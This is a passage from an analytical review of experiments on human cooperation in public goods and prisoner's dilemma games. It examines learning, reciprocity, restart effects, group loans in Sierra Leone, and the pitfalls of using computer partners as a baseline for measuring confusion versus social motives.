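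The instructions might explain the difference between the two experiments. Participants in Oxford knew that any coins they kept would go into their account, and that their income would be 40 coins minus what they put into the box plus what it paid out. They only had to judge whether the box was worth using, and they could safely keep everything. The students in Adelaide chose a number without anything to mark zero as safe, and they couldn't tell which part of their earnings came from tokens they had kept. A cautious person would therefore put less into the Oxford box but would have no reason to choose a low number in Adelaide. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the participants also differed, since Oxford recruited people who were not students.

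Burton-Chellew and West saw no need for social motives, because giving in the ordinary game in Oxford looked much like giving in the black box. In Adelaide, giving fell more than twice as fast in the ordinary game as it did among people who knew only their own earnings, and Bayer and colleagues concluded that something besides simple learning was at work. They have the stronger argument on that narrow point, because learning that reduces giving by 0.9 points a period cannot by itself account for a fall of 2.2 points.

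But disappointed cooperators may not account for the remaining 1.3 points. Participants in the ordinary game have read the rules, so a drop in earnings may prompt them to use those rules to work out what giving a token costs them. They can also copy others who give less. In Lausanne, earnings sped up the decline even among people who had the full rules. Comparing a hidden game with an ordinary one cannot reveal this effect. The Adelaide results are good evidence that blind trial and error is not the complete explanation, but weaker evidence against self-interested learning in general.

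### Individual paths behind the average

Average contributions fall smoothly, but individual contributions often do not. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would best explain a person's choices. The version used here assumes that people can switch between two hidden intentions, which the researchers interpret as cooperating and defecting.

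Hausladen and colleagues grouped participants whose contributions followed a similar course, even if the changes came in different rounds. In ten-round games, some people gave almost everything and then abruptly stopped, which could happen at any point in the game. Others cut back gradually or hardly changed at all. The researchers classed 21.4 percent of all participants as "Switchers", who often moved between high and low contributions. Switchers' giving was only weakly related to what the others gave, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the remaining participants. Switchers made up 41 percent of participants in seven-round games, 34 percent in ten-round games, 10 percent in twenty-round games and 0 percent in thirty-round games.

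Hausladen and colleagues describe the switching as continuous experimentation rather than noise or gradual learning. It does not look like the steady improvement that an average curve suggests, but it resembles the zigzagging and wide searches that Nax and colleagues found in the black box, and people who are testing what pays would be expected to settle down in longer games. Hausladen and colleagues' model used participants' own contributions and the average contribution of the others. They did not test whether people switched after their earnings fell, so the results cannot establish whether people were learning from their earnings. The games of different lengths also came from different experiments, so the absence of Switchers from the longest games may reflect differences between those experiments rather than learning.

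## Expecting the partner to give in return

A participant who only wants to earn money still has a reason to give if giving makes the others more generous later. Payoff-based learning doesn't cover this case, because the participant may not have made a mistake that their earnings could correct. Perceived reciprocity is a participant's belief, true or false, that a partner will give in return. People may hold this belief about human partners, computer partners, both or neither, and the comparison between human and computer partners gives a different result in each case.

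### Investment, magical thinking and habit

The word "reciprocity" covers several reasons for giving:

- Strategic cooperation is selfish, and it is a mistake only if the partner will not respond in later rounds.
- A participant may feel that giving makes the partner more likely to give in the same round. When both choose at once, this is always an error. Psychologists have called it an "illusion of control" or "quasi-magical thinking", as Yamagishi, Terai and colleagues (2007), in *The Social Exchange Heuristic*, explain.
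- A participant may have a habit of answering giving with giving, and of opening with a gift in the hope of an exchange. The habit pays in daily life, where people usually meet again. It costs money in a single game with a stranger, but the person following it may not be calculating at all.

None of these requires concern for others. Someone may also want to repay a kindness when they have nothing to gain. That does involve concern for others, but the behavior can look the same to an observer.

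Giving can be a profitable investment even if partners respond only slightly. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, each token given costs the giver 0.6 tokens. If each of the three partners responds by giving a tenth of a token more in every later round, the fund pays the original giver an extra 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 tokens a round. The giver then profits if more than five rounds remain.

A selfish player who thinks that some of the others might be conditional cooperators may earn more by giving early, to keep those people giving, and stopping near the end. Game theorists' standard objection to this kind of giving doesn't apply here, because it assumes that everyone is selfish and knows it. Under that assumption, nobody gives in the last round, because nobody can gain anything by it. Giving in the second-to-last round therefore can't influence anybody either, and the same reasoning carries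 back to the first round.

Yamakawa, Okano and Saijo (2015), in *Detecting motives for cooperation in public goods experiments*, designed an experiment to separate motives that require several rounds from those that would operate in a single round. They found that the multi-round motives played an important role, while confusion and the single-round motives, which included altruism, warm glow and dislike of inequality, played minor ones. Their multi-round category combines selfish investment, failure to reason back from the last round, and reciprocity, so not all of it is calculated self-interest. But if they are right, much of the cooperation that disappears when a computer replaces a person in a repeated game was based on expectations about the future.

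### How the belief distorts the subtraction

Imagine participants who give 40 of their 100 tokens when they play repeatedly with people. They give 10 because they misunderstand the payoffs, 10 because they care about the others, and 20 because they expect the others to repay them. With computers, the 10 tokens of concern drop out. What happens to the other 20 depends on how they think the computers behave:

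| Participants who think computers respond | Given to people | Given to computers | Counted as confusion | Counted as social motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| None | 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Participants have the same motives for giving to people in all three rows. The subtraction triples the estimate of confusion if everyone expects the computers to respond, and triples the estimate of social motives if nobody does. In each case, the other estimate is correct. When the estimate of social motives is tripled, a researcher who equates social motives with altruism will think that people are three times as altruistic as they are.

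The last row produces an even split between kindness and confusion, much like those in several of the computer-partner experiments. Those splits may have arisen differently, but the totals alone can't rule out this explanation.

A person who expects a pre-set program to respond is confused about the program. But this doesn't show that they are confused when they do the same thing with people, who often do respond. The subtraction is meant to explain giving in the human game, where the same expectation may be accurate.

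### Betraying a program that would have cooperated

The second kind of bias appears in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* (Taheri, Rotshtein and Beierholm, 2018). In this study, 53 young adults in Birmingham played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. They played some blocks with another participant and others with a computer, and a message before each block told them which partner they had. The screen labelled the two options "cooperate" and "betray".

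Each player won 30 pence if both cooperated and lost 10 pence if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player won 50 pence and the other lost 30. Cooperating therefore cost a player 20 pence in the current trial whatever the partner did, while the partner's cooperation was always worth 60 pence to the player.

The computer cooperated in the first trial. After that it copied the participant's previous choice (tit-for-tat) in 80 percent of trials and chose at random in the other 20 percent. If its random choices were evenly split, cooperating raised the chance that the computer would cooperate next time from 10 to 90 percent. That increase was worth 48 pence on average, while cooperating cost 20. A participant who always cooperated would have earned about 24 pence a trial, and one who always betrayed would have lost about 4.

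A selfish person who knew the computer's program would have cooperated with it until the last trial of each block. Participants did not know the program, and they cooperated significantly less with the computer than with people. In interviews afterwards, some said people are generally more cooperative. They also said they could influence a human partner but not the computer, which they thought chose at random.

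Here, the usual subtraction would treat cooperation with the computer as confusion, although cooperating was the most profitable choice and betraying was the mistake. It would also attribute the additional cooperation with people to social motives, although some participants evidently hoped to influence their partner.

The study doesn't establish how much of the difference came from such beliefs. Taheri and colleagues do not report how many interviewees held them, and acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of beliefs about influence from the effect of how socially acceptable it is to betray a person. Human partners may also have behaved differently from the program. Participants had met their human partner at the briefing and knew that person was in the next room, so the word "betray" probably seemed harsher to them than it did when they played with the program.

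Beliefs about influence probably aren't the only reason people cooperate with machines. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, cognitive differences between participants predicted how close they came to optimal play, while non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. The label "confusion" would not distinguish these two effects.

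### Returning a gift in a single game

To test whether people return cooperation when they have nothing to gain, researchers can have one player move first. The second player learns what the first did, chooses once, and the game ends. The second player therefore cannot cooperate in the hope of being repaid in later rounds, and cannot imagine influencing a choice the first player has already made.

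In an experiment by Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi, *Social exchange and reciprocity: confusion or a heuristic?* (2000), 62 percent of second players cooperated after the first player had cooperated. Yamagishi and colleagues list similar figures from other experiments: 75 percent in Japan, 61 percent in the United States and 73 percent in South Korea. When the first player defected, between 88 and 100 percent of second players defected too.

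These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that magical thinking explains most cooperation. If people cooperate because they feel they can bring about the partner's cooperation, they should stop when that cooperation is already certain, but most still cooperated. *Social Projection or the Application of Human Models* (2012) contrasts these results with earlier work by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, who had expected second players to defect once they knew that the first had cooperated.

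First players also seem to expect a return. In four comparisons from the same line of research, they cooperated more often than people who had to choose at the same time as their partner:

| Country | Moving first | Both choosing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 83% | 56% |
| Japan | 59% | 38% |
| United States | 56% | 36% |
| South Korea | 55% | 46% |

A selfish first player can have a good reason to cooperate. In a later experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, each player could keep 400 yen or give it to the partner, who received double. If 62 percent of second players give after receiving a gift and none give after receiving nothing, a first player who gives up 400 yen can expect 496 yen back. Participants who already knew which game they would play estimated that the partner was 51 percentage points more likely to give if they gave first. If they were right, giving first would increase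 what they received by 411 yen on average, barely more than the 400 yen they gave up.

This calculation cannot explain why 60 percent of participants in the same experiment gave when both players chose at once, or why some second players returned a gift. Those second players may have wanted to be fair or followed a habit.

Kiyonari and colleagues tried to distinguish habit from confusion by having participants play for either real money or symbolic points. Participants cooperated more when real money was at stake. They also expected more cooperation in return from their partners, according to Terai and Yamagishi's summary in *交換関係の形成と互酬的協力行動への期待* ("The formation of exchange relations and the expectation of reciprocal cooperation"). Carelessness should become rarer when it costs money, so the result counts against simple confusion.

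The comparison with symbolic points is weaker evidence against concern for others. Symbolic points work somewhat like an asocial control, because a partner who receives them gains nothing, so a fair-minded person has no reason to share them. But the giver also loses nothing by sharing them, which isn't true with a computer partner. The comparison therefore changes both what the partner gains and what the giver loses.

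Kiyonari and colleagues proposed that people follow a "social exchange heuristic", a rule of thumb of aiming for mutual cooperation when they think they are in an exchange. Yamagishi and colleagues justify the rule by comparing two mistakes. Someone who mistakes a single meeting for the start of a relationship loses the 400 yen that one gift costs in their game, while someone who makes the opposite mistake loses all the future gains from the relationship. If the relationship would have brought ten further exchanges, each worth 400 yen to each person, those gains are 4,000 yen, so giving is worthwhile whenever the chance that the relationship will continue is more than one in ten.

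Yamagishi and colleagues tested the idea on 105 Japanese students, who could each give a partner any part of 800 yen. The experimenter doubled whatever they gave. Half of the students learned they already had a partner, and the other half learned the experimenter would match them with one after everyone had decided. The first group gave 335 yen on average and the second gave 219. All of them knew a real person would receive the money, so an altruist had no reason to give less in the second group. But most of the difference came from men, and it was only just statistically significant for the whole sample.

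Afterwards, 94 percent of participants who already had a partner said they would be more satisfied if both players gave everything than if only the other player did, compared with 73 percent of those without one. This preference differs from the mistake Ferraro and Vossler's participants described, which was about which choice earned the most money. Someone who knows that exploiting a partner pays better and would still rather not do it has a social preference in the ordinary sense. But that preference is fragile if it depends on whether the experimenter matches people before or after they choose.

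The habit of expecting something in return can also bias a computer-partner experiment in either direction. Participants who see a program as a member of their group may give to it out of habit, and the researcher will attribute their giving to confusion. If only humans trigger the habit, the researcher will attribute the resulting giving to concern for others.

### When a finished game starts again

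In a 1988 experiment by Andreoni, groups played the ten announced rounds and then learned that they would play some more. Their giving had declined, but it went up again after the restart. This rise, called the restart effect, is hard to explain if the decline was entirely due to learning, since people who have learned that giving loses money should not forget it during a short announcement.

A selfish investor has a reason to start giving again. In the example with an MPCR of 0.4, a token given in the tenth and last round loses 0.6 tokens. If the experimenter then announces ten more rounds, a token given in the first of them can bring 0.12 tokens in each of the nine that follow, or 1.08 in all. Fair-minded people might also start again because they hope the others will treat the new game as a fresh start. Confused people may think they should try again because the game is new.

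Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, first reproduced the restart effect and then changed the game in two ways. In one condition, contributions were invisible, so participants could no longer affect what the rest of their group did. The restart effect disappeared. In the other condition, participants knew that their partners were computers replicating decisions people had made. The restart effect still occurred, although nobody could benefit from it.

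Burton-Chellew concluded that a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs can explain the restart effect, and that altruism cannot. The condition with invisible contributions is strong evidence that people resume contributing partly to influence others. An unseen contribution still raises the others' earnings, so anyone who resumes contributing only to benefit them should do so whether or not the contribution is visible.

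But an altruist with stable preferences shouldn't give more after the restart in either case, because the announcement changes neither what giving a token costs them nor how much it helps the others. They give the same amount throughout, so an experiment that measures the jump will not detect them. The disappearance of the jump is therefore not evidence that the remaining giving was selfish.

The result is also consistent with some people wanting fair shares. They start giving again if they expect others to do so. When contributions are hidden, they can work out that selfish members no longer have a reason to set an example, and may rightly expect less from the group. A generous person may also want to set an example, because more giving by the others benefits everybody, but hiding contributions removes that reason too.

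The condition with computers addresses a different objection. Neither fairness nor a correct understanding of strategy is a reason to give more after a restart when the partners are pre-programmed, so some participants must have been following a habit or a false belief. A jump can therefore occur without concern for others. To learn whether such concern contributes to the jump among people, researchers have to subtract one jump from the other, which has the same problems as before.

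If participants had merely forgotten the payoffs when the game restarted, their contributions should have jumped in both conditions. They did not jump when contributions were invisible, so the mistake probably involves contributions that others can see or respond to. A false belief that computers repay gifts would fit this pattern, and so would a habit of matching the group combined with an expectation that its contributions will go up.

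An earlier version of the paper supports the explanation based on matching. In it, Burton-Chellew also reported that suitably programmed computers could reverse the usual decline, so that participants gave gradually more towards the end of the game. Strategic investment should fade as the end approaches, even among participants who wrongly think that computers respond. The rise therefore suggests that participants were following the computers' contributions, as participants in Ferraro and Vossler's study had done.

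Many researchers had used the restart effect as proof of altruism, and the two conditions show that it isn't. Altruism could still play a part in public goods games, though, and the paper's title claims more than an experiment on a temporary jump in contributions can support.

### Group loans in Sierra Leone

Similar rebounds occur outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Borrowers chose their own groups, typically of five people. Each group split a loan equally and repaid it in monthly instalments that took about a quarter of a borrower's expected profits. If a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future loans.

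The researchers measured how much of each instalment a group paid within 30 days and how promptly it paid anything at all. They call the second measure cooperative effort, because even a group short of cash can make a small payment on time. Among groups that went on to another loan, both measures fell during each loan and rebounded at the start of the next:

| | Average change per month during a loan | Average change at the start of a new loan |
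|---|---|---|
| Share of the instalment paid | −0.64 points | +4.24 points |
| Cooperative effort | −0.97 points | +2.87 points |

A new loan reversed six to seven months of average decline in payments and about three months of decline in effort. Payments and effort rebounded more with each new loan, but then declined faster. Because the lender usually excluded groups that had repaid badly, the researchers looked separately at the 197 groups that received five loans, and found the same pattern.

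Sabin and colleagues argue that learning is not the explanation, because the members and rules stayed largely the same from one loan to the next. If people had gradually learned that they could get away with paying less, they should not have needed to learn it again after each new loan.

Strategy also seems an unlikely explanation. The lender set no limit on the number of loans, so there was no known last round. A borrower who planned to cheat would have done best to keep the money at once, because paying for months and then letting the group fail wastes everything already paid.

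They think motivation and effort wear off and that a new loan revives them. Before each loan, the lender's staff reminded members of their responsibilities, which the company called "resensitizing" them. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members who had become "relaxed", "lethargic" or "tired of paying". In 91 percent of the interviewed groups, members reported that somebody had paid less than their share at some point.

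Repaying a group loan differs from giving in a linear public goods game, where giving loses money whatever the others do. Suppose five borrowers owe 100 each and the other four have paid 400. The fifth can pay 100 and keep the group's credit, or keep the 100 and lose it. A selfish person pays if future credit is worth more than 100. If the others have paid only 300, the fifth person's 100 may be wasted, because the group is still 100 short. High repayment therefore doesn't prove that borrowers care about others, nor can we conclude from low repayment that they understood the incentives.

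Borrowers in Sierra Leone could also realistically expect others in their group to respond. Members knew one another, covered for people who fell behind, and shamed or shunned those who would not pay. Many told interviewers they paid their own share out of solidarity, but others wanted a bigger loan or feared embarrassment. The lender recorded only each group's total payment, so the researchers could not match these motives with individual payments, and no borrowers were grouped with computers for comparison.

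The new loans also involved more than a restart. Borrowers received fresh money and a reminder at the same time, so either could have caused the rebound. The argument against strategy gives good reason to doubt that borrowers planned a betrayal near the end, but less reason to doubt that they paid a little less each month and gambled that a friend would make up the difference.

For laboratory experiments, the study mainly adds another possible cause of a rebound. Contributions can recover because something renews people's faded commitment, even if they neither misunderstood the rules nor saw a new chance to influence others. But weariness that builds over months of payments is less likely to explain behavior over ten rounds in an afternoon. It also cannot explain why Burton-Chellew's restart effect disappeared when contributions were invisible, unless a fresh start motivates people only when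 others can see what they do.

### Designing the expectation out

Experimenters can remove some expectations of a return, but each change deals with only part of the problem:

| Change to the experiment | Giving to earn more later | Belief in same-round influence | Habit of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce fixed computer choices in advance | Gone with computers only | Gone with computers only | Remains |
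| Play only one round | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Hide contributions in a repeated game | Gone | Remains | May weaken |
| Play one round and show the partner's choice first | Gone | Gone | Remains |

Houser and Kurzban's advance announcement gave participants a good reason not to expect a response from the computers, but people in the human groups could still give in the hope that others would give in return. When a precaution applies only to the computers, the first row of the numerical example becomes the second, because researchers then count self-interested giving as social motives instead of confusion.

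One-shot play removes later rounds from both conditions, so participants have no reason to expect a partner to give in return. But they also have no time to learn, so confusion is likely to be at its highest. Hiding contributions keeps the repeated game and still lets people benefit their partners. But it also removes information that participants might have used to match the group or judge what is fair, so giving may change for reasons unrelated to strategy.

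The contribution tables from one-shot games are close to the design in the last row, because participants respond to amounts they can't change. People still matched the computers' contributions in those tables, so expecting a return can't fully explain the matching, though a habit of exchange could.

Researchers can also ask participants what they expect. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports on a prisoner's dilemma that 203 people in Japan and 201 in the United States played with either a human or an AI agent. The Japanese participants cooperated almost equally with both, at 41 and 42 percent. The Americans' cooperation rate was 49 percent with humans and 36 percent with AI agents, a significant difference in a one-sided test. Yet people in both countries expected about as much cooperation from AI agents as from humans, so low expectations don't seem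 to explain why the Americans cooperated less with AI agents.

Measuring perceived reciprocity requires more than asking whether the partner will cooperate. Two participants may both put the chance at 50 percent, while one thinks it is fixed and the other thinks it depends on what they do. Yamagishi and colleagues therefore asked how likely the partner was to give if the participant gave first, and how likely if the participant did not. The difference between the two answers measures perceived reciprocity.

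Even then, a reported expectation may be a result of the choice rather than its cause, because people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them. It is safer to combine the questions with a design in which expecting a return should not affect giving. In the numerical example, hiding contributions from both kinds of partner would lower giving to people from 40 tokens to 20 and giving to computers to 10, whatever participants had believed about the computers. The remaining gap of 10 tokens would equal the true concern for others, provided that people misunderstood the payoffs equally in both conditions and did not follow a habit of exchange only with humans.

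## Other motives that survive when the partner is a machine

A participant may know that keeping everything pays best and that a computer will never return a gift, and still give to it. Houser and Kurzban mentioned a few possible reasons, such as wanting to save the experimenter money. Researchers who subtract giving to computers from giving to people count these gifts as confusion, so they can overestimate confusion even when nobody expects anything in return.

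### Saving the experimenter money

The experimenter keeps whatever participants don't earn. In Houser and Kurzban's game, participants earned one cent for each token they kept and half a cent for each token they gave. Giving a token to computers therefore cost the participant half a cent and saved the experimenter the same amount. The average participant gave the computers about 143 tokens over ten rounds, saving the experimenter about 72 cents.

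Giving to human partners costs the experimenter money. A token put in the fund pays a group of four people two cents in total, while a kept token pays only one. People who want to protect the experimenter's budget should therefore give more to computers and less to people, which narrows the gap in giving that researchers use to measure social motives.

Participants might give to computers to save the experimenter money, but giving up half a cent this way saves the experimenter only half a cent. That makes sense only to someone who values the experimenter's money as much as their own. With three human partners, giving up the same half cent earns them 1.5 cents in total.

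Frank (1998), in *Good news for experimenters*, tested whether participants in an ultimatum game care about the experimenter's money. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither player gets anything, and the experimenter normally keeps the money. Frank compared this arrangement with one in which the unclaimed money was burnt, and observed no difference. This is reassuring, but a player who rejects a low offer may be too annoyed to think about the experimenter. A mild wish to save the experimenter money could therefore go unnoticed in this game and still matter in a calmer one.

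Kindness to the experimenter might add a constant amount to what people give computers, but it cannot explain why they give more when the computers contribute more or have higher nominal gains. In the contribution table that participants filled in at Lausanne, each token given to computers saved the experimenter 0.6 tokens whatever the computers contributed. Someone who gave for the experimenter's sake should have entered the same number throughout, but most participants gave more when the computers did. In the Tennessee experiment, each token given to a virtual player saved the experimenter one cent whatever the player's nominal gain, but participants gave more when that gain was higher.

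An experimenter could remove the motive by destroying the money participants don't claim, but von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) point out in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* that destroying money is illegal in many countries. Giving it to somebody else would only create a new beneficiary.

### Who receives the computer's earnings

Participants may also wonder what happens to the money a computer partner earns. Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 experiments with machine partners and found that 132 did not mention this. Another 14 described the machine as earning the money itself, and five made clear that nobody would get it. Seven experiments paid the money to an uninvolved person, and two paid it to the machine's programmer.

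To find out whether this matters, von Schenk and colleagues ran an online experiment in the United States with 899 decision makers. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the decision maker. In some games the partner was passive. In others, the partner had first chosen whether to let the participant decide. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human partner or to a machine with one of five descriptions:

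| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Generous choices | Gap from a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.9% | |
| Machine, another participant receives the money | 24.3% | 5.6 points |
| Machine, its programmer receives the money | 23.5% | 6.4 points |
| Machine, no information | 14.5% | 15.5 points |
| Machine, which keeps the money | 13.4% | 16.5 points |
| Machine, nobody receives the money | 9.4% | 20.6 points |

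A researcher who treated the machine as a neutral baseline would estimate social motives at anywhere from 5.6 to 20.6 points, depending on the instructions. The smallest estimates are the easiest to dismiss, because a person still benefited in those conditions. But participants who are given no information may also imagine a human recipient, and the researcher would then unknowingly use a baseline that includes concern for a person.

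The programmer was in fact one of the experimenters, who kept the money for the research budget. Participants made more than twice as many generous choices in this condition as when nobody received the money, which complicates Frank's conclusion. But they may have wanted to reward somebody for building the machine, which is a different motive from saving a laboratory money.

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated that participants who were already ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's earnings by a pound, about 31 pence if the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing if no person would benefit. Even in that last case, some participants still considered the combined total of the two payoffs. This matters for public goods games, in which a token given to a group of four at an MPCR of 0.4 raises the total on paper by 0.6 tokens, even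 if three of the four shares go to computers and nobody receives them. A participant who likes to see a large total could give to computers while fully understanding that doing so lowers their own earnings.

In the Lausanne experiment, participants knew that only they would earn anything, yet they gave computers 89 percent as much as they gave people. In the American experiment, participants were only 31 percent as generous to a machine as to a person when nobody received the machine's earnings. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the experiments involved different people and different kinds of choices. But a general inclination to be kind to machines should also have appeared in the American experiment's simple choices, and it mostly did not. Much of the giving to computers in public goods games therefore probably comes from features of those games, such as payoffs that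 are hard to work out or a table that seems meant to be filled in with rising answers.

When von Schenk and colleagues gave participants no information about the machine's earnings, 42 percent thought after playing that nobody received the money, and only 4 percent thought that the experimenter kept it. Among 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play, the figures were 18 and 21 percent, respectively. The researchers concluded that players had adopted the belief that made selfishness easier to justify. Because players reported their beliefs after choosing, they may have acted selfishly first and justified it afterward. Different assistants also classified the two groups' answers, which could account for part of the difference.

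Experimenters can remove most of the uncertainty about who receives the money by telling participants and checking that they remember. Katuščák and Miklánek went further by giving all the money to real people in every condition. They still attributed at least 40 percent of conditional cooperation to confusion and the influence of irrelevant numbers, so doubts about the recipient can't fully explain matching.

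### Looking greedy and feeling greedy

People may give because they don't want to look selfish. Even when their partner is a computer, the experimenter will see their choices, and other participants might find out. In their experiment on feedback between rounds, Burton-Chellew and Guérin told participants that no other participant would see what they gave to computers, that the decision would have no later consequences, and that it would not affect what other participants earned. Participants then answered five true-or-false questions about the situation and saw the correct answers. Most still gave something, so they must have had a reason other than impressing other participants.

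Participants may still have wanted to look generous to the experimenter. But at the end of the same experiment, most of those asked admitted to selfish or competitive motives when playing with people. It would be odd for them to admit this so readily if they had paid to hide it from the same researchers a few minutes earlier. An experimenter could rule out the wish to look generous by arranging the payments so that nobody, including the experimenter, can connect a person with their choices.

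Anonymity doesn't remove a participant's wish to look good to themselves. A contributor to *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests treating choices in such games as statements about what sort of person one is, possibly addressed to oneself. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* rejects this as a rational explanation for giving to computers, arguing that there is nothing to feel good about when nobody benefits. That seems too quick, because some people may dislike being the one who takes everything, even when nobody is harmed.

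This feeling is probably weak in most people, however. Participants in the American experiment made two thirds fewer generous choices when they knew that nobody would receive the machine's earnings. Those who got no information could keep the money and still think well of themselves by deciding that nobody would lose. If people protect their self-image this way, the excuse makes them less generous to machines, and researchers will not mistake much of this motive for confusion.

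The Lausanne researchers' pre-filled tables come close to testing the self-image motive. More participants gave computers nothing when the entries were already set to zero than when they were blank. Leaving a zero in place may feel less greedy than typing one. But it also takes less effort, and an unsure participant may read the zeros as advice, so we can't attribute the difference to self-image alone. A cleaner test would keep the table blank and vary only whether the instructions remind participants that their gifts help nobody.

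### Doubting that the partners are programs

If participants suspect that the "computers" are really people, they have the usual social reasons to give to them. Suppose that concern for others would lead a participant to give $s$ more tokens to a person than to a machine. In the computer condition, the participant thinks there is a probability $p$ that the partners are people, and in the human condition a probability $q$ that they are computers. If the participant adjusts their giving in proportion, the measured gap is

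$$\text{gap} = (1 - q)\,s - p\,s = (1 - p - q)\,s$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, a true difference of 30 tokens would be measured as 21. Doubt about either kind of partner therefore makes social motives look weaker than they are.

The same formula shows how much doubt would be needed to explain the results without any confusion. In Lausanne, participants who fully trusted the description of their human partners would have had to be about 89 percent sure, on average, that the computers were people too. This is hard to believe, because they had just confirmed that they were playing only with the computer, in a laboratory that forbids deception. The corresponding figure for Houser and Kurzban's experiment is 54 percent, which is more plausible but still very high. Smaller doubts could still have inflated the estimates of confusion in both experiments.

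In the American experiment, participants' choices depended heavily on a few sentences about who would receive the machine's earnings. This would be very unlikely if most of them had ignored or disbelieved the instructions. That is encouraging for computer-partner experiments in general, although trust in the instructions may vary between groups.

The sealed envelopes in virtual-player experiments let participants check that the partners' choices were fixed in advance, but they don't let participants check whether a living person will collect the partners' earnings. Running the computer condition with one participant at a time might help, since nobody else would be in the room to mistake for a partner. Participants in the human condition would also have to sit alone, perhaps connected from separate rooms, or the two conditions would differ in another way.

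### Treating machines as social beings

A participant may fully believe that the partner is a program and still react to it as if it were a person. In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people do this automatically. Their theory, "computers are social actors", is based on experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational programs, mentions a finding especially relevant to public goods games. People cooperated more with a computer when it was on their team, even if only a colour defined the team.

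Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the best-known of these experiments, which tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People usually judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks than when someone else does, so if they are polite to computers, they should give higher ratings on the same machine.

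In the original 1994 experiment, the average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with ten people in each condition. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. The replication does not rule out a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but it does rule out an effect close to the original one.

Heyselaar thinks people treat machines socially only while the technology is new to them. That fits the two results, but so does a simpler explanation, that the original experiment's large difference was partly due to chance because it had so few participants. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite to both. Both average ratings were close to the higher of the two original ones, which offers some support for this.

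Giving tokens to a computer costs participants money, unlike being polite to one. Burton-Chellew and Guérin collected their data in 2018 and 2019, only a few years before Heyselaar's replication, and most participants still gave to computer partners with no face or voice. If desktop computers no longer prompt even politeness, social habits are unlikely to explain most of that giving.

Other motives may explain some of the cooperation with computers. The Lausanne researchers cite an earlier study in which participants who agreed more strongly that they had acted "as if they were playing with humans" also cooperated more with computers. But the statement is ambiguous, because a confused participant who thinks that matching the group pays best will play the same way with both kinds of partner and can truthfully agree with it.

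Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people behaved much the same with computer characters as earlier participants had with people. Their 200 participants knew they were playing with a computer. In the ultimatum game, the participant and the computer each contributed to a pot, and the computer usually proposed the split. Participants accepted 99 percent of equal splits but only 25 percent of offers of a tenth of the pot. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 60 percent of the time, compared with an average of 47 percent in 130 experiments in which people played once.

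The rejected offers are the more interesting result, because turning down a program's offer costs money and punishes nobody. But the researchers paid participants their average earnings over 51 rounds, so rejecting a tenth of a £12 pot lost them little more than two pence. People may follow a social reflex when it costs so little and suppress it when more money is at stake. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret, because two of the three programmed opponents responded to participants' earlier moves, and a selfish player could have gained by cooperating with them.

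Bland and colleagues did not randomly assign people to human or computer opponents in the main experiment. They compared their results with published ones and reported only that games with a human confederate had shown no significant difference during piloting. They note that other studies found people more willing to reject unfair offers from humans than from computers.

The appearance of the machine may matter too. Participants in this experiment faced cartoon-like characters, and Bland and colleagues suggest replacing these with a picture of a computer or a grey circle to see whether the human appearance affects behaviour. But people don't always treat a machine with a human-like body as they would treat a person. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of considerateness for use with robots and found that people were not considerate to robots in the way they are to other people. *Linguistic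 perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* proposes that chatbots may still prompt social responses because they are new and give off more social cues than a desktop computer. If so, a bare list of numbers would be a better baseline for measuring confusion than a partner that chats with participants.

### Whether the control is a different game

The economist Camerer replied to the original black-box experiment in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013). He thought its way of comparing preferences with mistakes might be useful for studying other species, but argued that in humans, evidence from different experimental treatments, cultures and brain research favours deliberate concern for others over error. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also cite him for the more specific objection that the modified games differ from the original. The changes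 may alter behaviour in ways that nobody has measured, so researchers can't assume that a result from one game holds in the other.

Burton-Chellew and West see the black box as the way to rule out any urge to help computers. They argue that it has so little social content that social psychology could not plausibly explain what participants do with it.

Showing participants no partner is a good answer to most of the alternative motives, because they can't treat a partner as a person, suspect that it is one or wonder who receives its earnings. They also can't deliberately give money to the experimenter, because they don't know that putting coins in the box loses money. Yet in Oxford they started by putting in about as much as people usually give, so none of these motives is needed to produce that level of giving.

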